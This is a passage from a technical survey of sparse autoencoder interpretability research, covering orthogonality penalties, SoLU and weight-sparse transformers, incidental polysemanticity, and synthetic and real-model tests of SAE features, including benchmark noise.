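The best argument for a mild orthogonality penalty is that neither squared error nor L1 prevents duplicate latents. Two latents with the same direction can split a feature's strength in any proportion, like identical variables in the lasso. For example, one might fire on "dog" in some sentences and the other in the rest. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that latents with different encoders can have nearly the same decoder direction, so comparing encoders would miss these duplicates.

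A squared penalty suits this problem because it pushes features apart in proportion to their overlap, almost ten times as hard at a similarity of 0.95 as at 0.10. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a related penalty to discourage the SAE from learning several latents for "dog". The penalty makes the encoder of one general latent orthogonal to the decoders of the others. With this penalty and a small L1 penalty, the SAE had fewer latents that never fire.

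A broader argument for orthogonality is that an activation has infinitely many decompositions, so an SAE without nearly orthogonal directions may not find the true one. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) takes the point about decompositions from Till's essay *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024), which was also an early warning that an L1 penalty may cause composition. But forcing directions to be nearly orthogonal helps only if the true directions are nearly orthogonal themselves.

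If the features' true directions aren't orthogonal, a penalty that forces the latents to be orthogonal creates new mixtures. Suppose again that two features never fire together and have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The closest orthogonal pair that treats both equally is about $(0.95, -0.32)$ and $(0.32, 0.95)$. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the first latent has the value 0.95 and the second has the value 0.32, so the second latent fires on the wrong inputs. Both directions are also wrong for interventions. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal these problems, because the reconstruction is still perfect. If only one latent may fire, the error is still just 0.10.

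OrtSAE's small loss in explained variance is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Its latents on Gemma-2-2B had an average similarity of 0.112 to their nearest neighbours, compared with 0.354 for BatchTopK. For 65,536 random directions in that model's 2,304 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.09, so the penalty removed nearly all the overlap above the random level. Some of that overlap came from absorption, as the absorption scores confirm. Nobody has measured how much of the rest came from related concepts that the language model itself represents with similar directions.

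The angles between directions also depend on the choice of inner product. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) calls directions nearly orthogonal under an inner product that replaces $d_i \cdot d_j$ with $d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_j$, where $D$ is the dictionary. If the dictionary consists of two different directions in a plane, such as $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, they are always orthogonal under this inner product. Directions in superposition cannot all be exactly orthogonal under either inner product.

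Several newer methods are designed to penalize only harmful overlap. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes a latent when its direction can be rebuilt from a few others, which targets blends such as "red square" rather than every pair of similar latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. This encourages orthogonality between levels of a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", while allowing overlap within a level, such as between "dog" and "wolf".

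Jin and colleagues argue that equal pressure on all latents can push rare ones away from correct directions before they settle. Their own penalty compares each latent $i$ with its nearest neighbour $j$:

$$\rho_{ij}^2\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_j\|_2\big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero, and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s values across a batch. Suppose a batch of 100 inputs has 30 with "animal" alone and 10 with both "animal" and "dog". Full absorption lowers the total L1 norm from 50 to 44, but it raises the sum of the L2 norms of the two latents' $Z_i$ from 9.5 to 9.9. It also raises $\rho^2$ from 0 to 0.5, so the penalty discourages absorption in two ways. This effect is weaker for rare latents because they have few non-zero values in a batch.

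In the five-seed comparison, this method had an absorption rate of 0.066, slightly better than OrtSAE's 0.082. Matryoshka SAEs had a lower rate of 0.036, but slightly worse reconstruction. The new penalty still treats similarity between directions as a sign of redundancy, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features whose directions partly align.

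## Can a network be trained to have sparse, readable neurons?

A sparse autoencoder describes a network that has already been trained. Sparsity can instead be built into the network's own training, so that people can read its neurons directly. This removes the need for a separate dictionary, which might not match the network's computation, but the constraint can make the network worse at its task.

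### Sparse activations or sparse weights

Researchers can limit either how many neurons are active at once or how many weights each neuron has. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, with a million weights between them. If only 10 neurons per layer can be active at once, explaining one output involves 10 neurons in each layer and the 100 weights between them. But other inputs activate other neurons, so any of the million weights may matter for some input. If each neuron in the second layer instead keeps only four incoming weights, there are 4,000 connections in total and they are the same for every input, but all the neurons may be active at once.

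Neither sparse connections nor sparse activations guarantee that a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron with two incoming weights, one from a "dog" feature and one from an "HTTP request" feature, is sparsely connected but still polysemantic. A neuron that rarely fires can also fire for two unrelated features.

Yan and colleagues' penalties on Llama models acted on activations, but their main tests measured behaviour, not readability.

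### Softmax linear units

A few months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons more readable without a penalty. They worked with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, whose neurons sit in components called MLP layers. They replaced the usual activation function with one called SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax:

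$$\text{SoLU}(h)_i = h_i\,\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

Large entries therefore suppress small ones. Take a layer with eight neurons and a feature whose pre-activations have length 4. If the feature is on one neuron, as $(4, 0, \dots, 0)$, SoLU returns about 3.5 for that neuron. If it is spread evenly over four neurons, as $(2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, each of the four values drops to 0.44 and the length drops to 0.88. The spread-out feature is a quarter as strong, which encourages features to align with single neurons during training.

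Using SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but it hurt performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, which subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the result to a standard size. With this addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones.

Evaluators looked at 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which was which. They spent one or two minutes per neuron on the texts that activated it most, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 42% and 33%, a difference of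 about five neurons out of 60, which could be chance. In a 16-layer model, adding the extra LayerNorm without SoLU gave about half the improvement.

But LayerNorm can undo what SoLU does. In the eight-neuron example, it rescales both outputs to the same length, so the spread-out feature reaches the next layer at full strength even though its activations looked negligible beforehand. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models passed on many features this way. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the idea that SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others.

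The readability test couldn't have detected this, because it used only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. A neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, and an architecture that favours readable strong activations may cause this difference.

### Equal loss, different neurons

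In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) avoided this problem by generating the features themselves. Their data had 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so an input contained eight on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 dimensions, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the strengths of all 512. For each neuron, they divided its largest response to any single feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

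Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates, but their numbers of monosemantic neurons varied widely. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and five more had two. The path training took therefore affected how readable the network became, but not how well it performed.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suppress interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases near −1. No neuron fires at that bias, so there is no gradient, and they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were about as monosemantic as the best ones trained with an L1 penalty on activations, and had similar task loss. The L1 penalty needed tuning because a strong one hurt performance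 and a weak one left more polysemantic neurons.

About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, roughly one for each of the 64 input dimensions. Starting with negative biases worked better in wider layers. With 256 to 512 neurons, it gave a slightly higher loss, but when the layer had more neurons than there were features, it gave a slightly lower loss as well as more monosemantic neurons. To reduce the compute that wide layers need, the researchers tried keeping only a random, fixed set of connections. Even modest sparsity of this kind raised the loss so much that dense layers performed better for the same amount of compute.

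### How an L1 penalty can cause polysemanticity

Having plenty of neurons doesn't guarantee that each feature gets its own, and an L1 penalty can be the reason. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed this in a small autoencoder with $n$ features and $m \ge n$ hidden neurons. Each input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Feature $i$ has a weight vector $W_i$ with one entry per neuron, and the network uses the same weights to write the feature into the hidden layer and to read it out. The loss is

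$$\sum_i \Big[(1-\|W_i\|_2^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda\|W_i\|_1\Big]$$

The first term rewards reconstructing each feature at full strength, and the second penalizes one feature for appearing in another's output. The third is an L1 penalty on activations, because the hidden activations for feature $i$ are the entries of $W_i$. The hidden layer has no ReLU, so the activations can be negative.

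Polysemantic neurons then arise in three steps.

1. The weights start at random values, so each feature has one neuron on which its weight happens to be largest.
2. The neurons compete for the feature. The first term of the loss pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all of them down at the same rate. Suppose a feature has weights $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Leaving out constant factors, the upward pushes are $(1 - 0.83)$ times the weights, or about 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05, and the downward push is 0.1. Only the largest weight grows, and the other two fall to zero.
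3. Sometimes two features, such as "dog" and "airplane", have their largest weight on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the second term pushes both down, and at least one feature loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it. Nothing then separates the features, and the neuron ends up near +1 for one and −1 for the other.

In a network with $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features start on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs in total, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about $n^2/4m$. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest network and four for the largest, even though the largest has 16 neurons for every feature.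 Avoiding polysemantic neurons through width alone would require the number of neurons to grow with the square of the number of features.

Dropping the sparsity penalty wouldn't make the neurons readable, because any rotation of the hidden layer would then give the same loss and nothing would align features with individual neurons. The penalty creates that alignment by making neurons compete to represent each feature, but this competition also makes it permanent when two features land on the same neuron by chance. A later paper by Lecomte and colleagues, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, proposes noise in the neurons as another possible cause of neurons that represent several features.

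The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the mechanism as established in simplified settings. It adds that a polysemantic response could result from a shortage of dimensions or an accident of initialization, and that the response alone isn't enough to tell which. The cause matters for choosing a remedy. For accidental cases, Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature. They present this as an untested idea.

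### A hard limit on active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) builds the TopK rule of sparse autoencoders into a language model. The five-layer model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps the values of only the eight most active. It sets the rest to exactly zero, so they can't carry weak signals for a later step to amplify, as neurons could in the SoLU models.

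Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 random neurons from the texts that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 86.6% for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. The improvement therefore came mostly from sparsity rather than width. This test is stricter than the one for SoLU because it includes texts that don't activate the neuron, though it still samples strong activations more often than weak ones.

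The dense model with the same loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times as many. A curve fitted to 35 models suggests that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. If that held for large models, readable neurons would be fairly practical, but all 35 models were tiny. In another experiment, the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

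### A hard limit on weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the weights instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and tightened the limit over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Training determined which connections survived, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had fixed a random set in advance. Gao and colleagues also limited activations mildly, allowing one in four to be non-zero.

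To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it. They gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel through which a layer receives or passes on information) an on-off switch, and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size by counting the non-zero weights between its remaining nodes.

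Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with a similar training loss. Part of this difference follows from the sparsity constraint. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 weights between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. Having fewer weights still makes a circuit easier to trace, because each weight has to be explained. Switching off only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the full model relies on them.

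The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Neither neuron stands for "single mark" or "double mark". They resemble the sum and difference that principal component analysis returned in the previous section's example. Here, however, the network uses them directly, so they are the right units for explaining what it does.

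Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute that average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction is better evidence than a readable label, although the researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Elsewhere in the models, some nodes had several meanings across the full training data, and circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several nodes.

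For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but increased the training loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made circuits smaller and reduced the loss. The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models.

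They suggest using small sparse models to explain dense ones instead. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test on where to put a colon had a weaker effect.

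Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly examined such models more closely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models at five levels of sparsity to measure how much conclusions about circuits depend on the sparsity level and the extraction method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge.

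### Correlation between features

None of these experiments varied the correlation between features. Jermyn and colleagues varied how common the features were, but the features always fired independently. The language models learned from books and web pages, from children's stories or from Python code that other language models had written. Concepts occur together in such text, but the researchers didn't control how often. We therefore can't tell from their results whether sparse training separates correlated concepts better or worse than independent ones.

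Lecomte and colleagues used data in which no two features ever occurred together, and the polysemantic neurons they found depend on this. If a neuron takes the value +1 for "dog" and −1 for "airplane", the two cancel when an input contains both, and the network reconstructs neither. In the comments on *Incidental polysemanticity*, one reader predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes fired together by chance. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely fire together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction.

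## Do sparse autoencoder features in language models stand up to tests?

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model mention the bridge in all its answers. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of what made sparse autoencoders popular. They also describe a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders to list the concepts that a language model represents while it adds two numbers, or after it has written the first line of a poem. Transcoders are sparse networks that predict a later layer's activations instead of rebuilding their own input.

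Researchers have also used sparse features to look for faults in models. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mention one study that found and removed a bias in a classifier, and another that found misaligned features in a preference model, which scores how much people would like a response. But they point out that such studies each examine a single example in detail, and not all compare the SAE with a strong alternative. These cases are good evidence that some latents pass the naming and intervention tests, but they don't show how common such latents are or whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

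### Recovery without correlation

The clearest failures come from artificial data, where the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions and made them activate independently, with 20 active on average. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the SAEs had enough latents, the right L0 and no correlated features to mix.

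When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

In a more realistic version, the most common features fired on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

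These percentages weight every feature equally, however rarely it fires. If the recovered features are the most common ones, TopK's 43% account for about 99% of all firings, and 8% of the features account for about 55%. In that case, TopK is much better for describing typical inputs than its score suggests, but bad for finding rare features, which may be what an auditor wants.

The test is also hard by the standards of sparse recovery. With 20 active features out of 3,200, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 101, which is more than the number of dimensions. Even a solver that knew all the directions would struggle to recover every code. The other active features typically add an error of about 0.45 to a dot product that should be about 1. Yet TopK found nearly all the directions when the features were equally common, so the data contained enough information to identify them. Correlation can't explain why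 the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features in every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

### A synthetic test with correlation and hierarchy

SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features and 768 dimensions, adds the complications that Korznikov and colleagues left out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each activation as follows.

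1. They draw one normally distributed random number per feature, with weak correlations between the numbers.
2. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the base firing probabilities range from 40% to 0.05%.
3. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. A child can fire only with its parent, at most one of the four siblings can fire, and a child's strength rises with its parent's.
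4. The activation is the weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a fixed offset. On average, a direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model always has more features than any SAE trained on it. They trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. For each latent, they found the most similar true feature and measured how well the latent's firing matched that feature's.

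Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 score, about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly to each other. Logistic-regression probes trained on labelled activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Nonlinear features can't explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.974, because the data were constructed as sums of feature directions. The directions the SAEs learned were also imperfect. In the 35 SAEs that Chanin (2026) trained on the same data for *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

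The fifth design, the matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, reconstructed activations best, but its features were among the worst. It has no separate encoder. Instead, it picks one latent at each of $k$ steps, choosing the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the part of the activation that is still unexplained. A single layer can't compute the best code for every input, so one might have expected this loop to improve the features too.

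To find out why it didn't, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their latents matched the true features less well. They conclude that the matching-pursuit loop exploits accidental overlaps.

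A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a feature has no latent of its own, so its contribution is left over. The loop then picks the latent closest to the leftover in direction. Among 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest has a cosine similarity of about 0.23 with the leftover, and using it removes about 5% of the leftover's squared length. In 1,536 dimensions, the figures are about 0.09 and less than 1%. A better solver can therefore lower the error by activating latents for features that aren't there.

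Random correlations seemed to matter less. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation strength setting from 0 to 0.25, F1 scores fell slightly and the results for directions were mixed. Explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, an exception they attribute to dead latents. Hedging would be expected to improve reconstruction while making the latents slightly worse.

However, the correlations in this test were weak at every setting. By the benchmark's formula, the random numbers behind two typical features have a correlation of about 0.05 in absolute value at the standard setting of 0.1. At high settings, the benchmark rescales the matrix, which keeps the figure near 0.08. Even then, two positively correlated features that each fire on 0.2% of inputs occur together only about twice as often as by chance. "December" and "Christmas" are surely more strongly correlated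 than that. Features in the trees depend on each other much more strongly, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that the trees and the overlap between directions hide the effect of the random correlations. The small effect in this test therefore isn't good evidence that SAEs cope well with correlated concepts.

In one variant, where each feature's strength varied a lot between inputs, SAEs with a plain L1 penalty had the most accurate directions of all five designs, though every design's F1 score fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. Part of the reason may be that widely varying strengths produce more inputs in which one feature is strong and the others are nearly absent, which an L1 penalty needs to find the true directions.

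### Why the two tests rank designs differently

Matryoshka SAEs came first in SynthSAEBench but did no better than BatchTopK on the independent features. Nested dictionaries help to prevent absorption, but independent features have no hierarchy and therefore no absorption, which partly explains the result. The smaller dictionaries also still have too few latents, which encourages mixtures of features.

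But Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last there too. The table gives the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents.

| Design | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | Similarity, $k = 20$ | Similarity, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
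| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK, so its first place doesn't contradict their results. The disagreement about Matryoshka must come from how the two groups trained or scored the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested dictionary its own loss for reviving dead latents, which improved results over the standard loss, most clearly at low L0. They also paired latents with features one-to-one, whereas Korznikov and colleagues let several features share the same closest latent. Neither group measured how much each difference contributes to the disagreement, so for now a ranking of SAE designs on synthetic data partly reflects how the SAEs were trained.

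### Naming

For real language models, nobody has a list of true features to compare with the latents. Korznikov and colleagues instead tested how well an SAE scores when part of it is random. They trained three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions throughout training. The *frozen encoder* keeps its random encoder weights, so training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

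The readability test was much like the one in *Sparse Transformer*. GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents per SAE and then used the descriptions to predict when each latent fired. Guessing would score 0.50. Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.90 and soft-frozen ones about 0.87. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The readable latents in the SAEs with restricted training included one for expressions about future events and deadlines and one for words about kindness.

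A readable description is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a feature of the language model. Text has so much structure that many directions will each respond to inputs that share a theme.

But the soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any target direction, if training moves it toward that target. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of starting close enough to a particular feature to match it fully, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to make a latent interpretable. Their comparison shows that the score doesn't distinguish rough matches from good ones.

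### Firing

To test whether a latent fires when a concept is present, researchers often train a classifier on only one or a few latents. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with a single latent, along with reconstruction and editing scores, for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
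| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report in their summary that SAEs with restricted training scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for a fully trained SAE. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different restricted SAEs, and neither of these matches the fully trained one on both tests. The one with the frozen decoder, which has the higher probing score of the two, also uses some information from the data, because its random directions follow the covariance of the model's activations.

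Across layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, but the gaps are small given how different the SAEs' directions are. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, one will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

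A stricter test is whether latents detect concepts better than the activations they came from. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted an L1-penalized classifier to them. They compared this classifier with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

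Their main measure simulates a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then checks it on test data. It tests whether adding SAE classifiers to the list improves the test result. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would choose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers would slightly lower average performance.

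That result isn't surprising, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the activation it came from, as Peng and colleagues note in their position paper. But if latents correspond to concepts, they should help when there are few labels or many wrong ones, because the classifier has less to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried as few as two training examples, class splits as unequal as 5% to 95%, and up to half the labels flipped at random. On average, SAEs gave no improvement in any of these settings.

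They also changed the test data, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE classifiers often performed worse on the changed data than plain logistic regression, partly because they relied on irrelevant latents. The classifier for the phrase "living room" used a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved its performance on the changed texts. When training data are correlated, a latent unrelated to the concept can still help a classifier, just as the lasso can select a wrong variable that is correlated with the right one.

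SAEs also did worse than other methods at detecting concepts in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It includes 500 concepts, with artificial texts that do or don't contain them. Peng and colleagues report that four methods detected the concepts better than SAEs, including logistic regression and asking a language model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results on a task related to safety, and announced in March 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

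### Intervention

The editing score in the table comes from a test called RAVEL. In a sentence about Paris, for example, the researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the city's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

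An edit that does nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to the score for no edit. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Both scores are near 0.5, so the Llama editing results give little evidence about either kind of SAE.

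The soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.728 in Gemma-2-2B is a more serious challenge, since it equals the trained SAE's score and is well above 0.5. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the random starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, the score fell only to 0.681. Precise directions seem to matter little for this kind of edit. This may be because the test involves learning which latents to swap, and several inaccurate latents may together do what one accurate latent would.

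AxBench tests steering, which means making a model include a concept in its answers. A typical case combines the question "where should I visit today?" with the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model grades the response on whether it is fluent, answers the question and includes the bridge. To steer with an SAE, Wu and colleagues found the latent that best predicted the concept and increased its value. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, as did fine-tuning the model. This result is compatible with the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, because the researchers there started from a latent they had found and chosen to show, while AxBench starts from a concept that may have no suitable latent.

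The way latents were chosen seems to explain part of the poor result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents using labelled data, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. They also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering. These results make SAEs look more useful for steering, but needing labels for every concept removes some of their appeal, since other methods can use the same labels.

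A latent can also be good for steering but useless for detection. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, some of them as pairs with opposite directions. If "hot" has direction $a$ and "cold" has direction $-a$, for example, a latent along $a$ counts as a match for both when the measure ignores signs, as it often does. The latent never fires on "cold", so switching it off has no effect there, but moving the activation backwards along its direction still makes the network treat the input as colder. Bal found five such pairs.

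In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features had a closely matching latent that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained one. Bal also checked 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a close match, and one of those failed the causal test. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate for language models, but they show why a close match in direction can't replace the firing and intervention tests.

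### Noise in the benchmarks

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin, one of its authors, examined six of the tests. He ran each one repeatedly on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and, where possible, checked the tests against the true answers in SynthSAEBench.

Two tests gave poor results. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents linked to the unwanted concept. *Targeted probe perturbation* switches off latents linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the SAEs trained.

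Chanin also built an artificial SAE with exactly the right directions and firings for the 4,096 most common features. It scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on the spurious-correlation test with ten latents removed. With 500 removed, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score worse on this test. The correlation between the rankings by accuracy of directions and by test score was −0.64.

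This weakens some results in earlier sections. OrtSAE's lead over BatchTopK at removing spurious correlations on Gemma was only 0.014. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs of this test is reliable only if it is at least 0.03 to 0.09, depending on how many latents the test removes. The same unreliability may explain why the two removal tests favoured different weightings of Matryoshka SAEs.

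Probing was more trustworthy. On synthetic data, its scores generally rose with the accuracy of the latents' directions, though it had trouble telling good SAEs from very good ones. The most reliable version uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 data sets. The comparison with partly random SAEs used an older version with five. For that version, Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference at 0.035 when the classifier uses one latent, and the gap between 0.692 and 0.721 is smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but a noisy test can still hide a real difference between two SAEs.

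Even the better tests rarely distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably told the variants apart. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other 27, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed.

### Agreement between training runs

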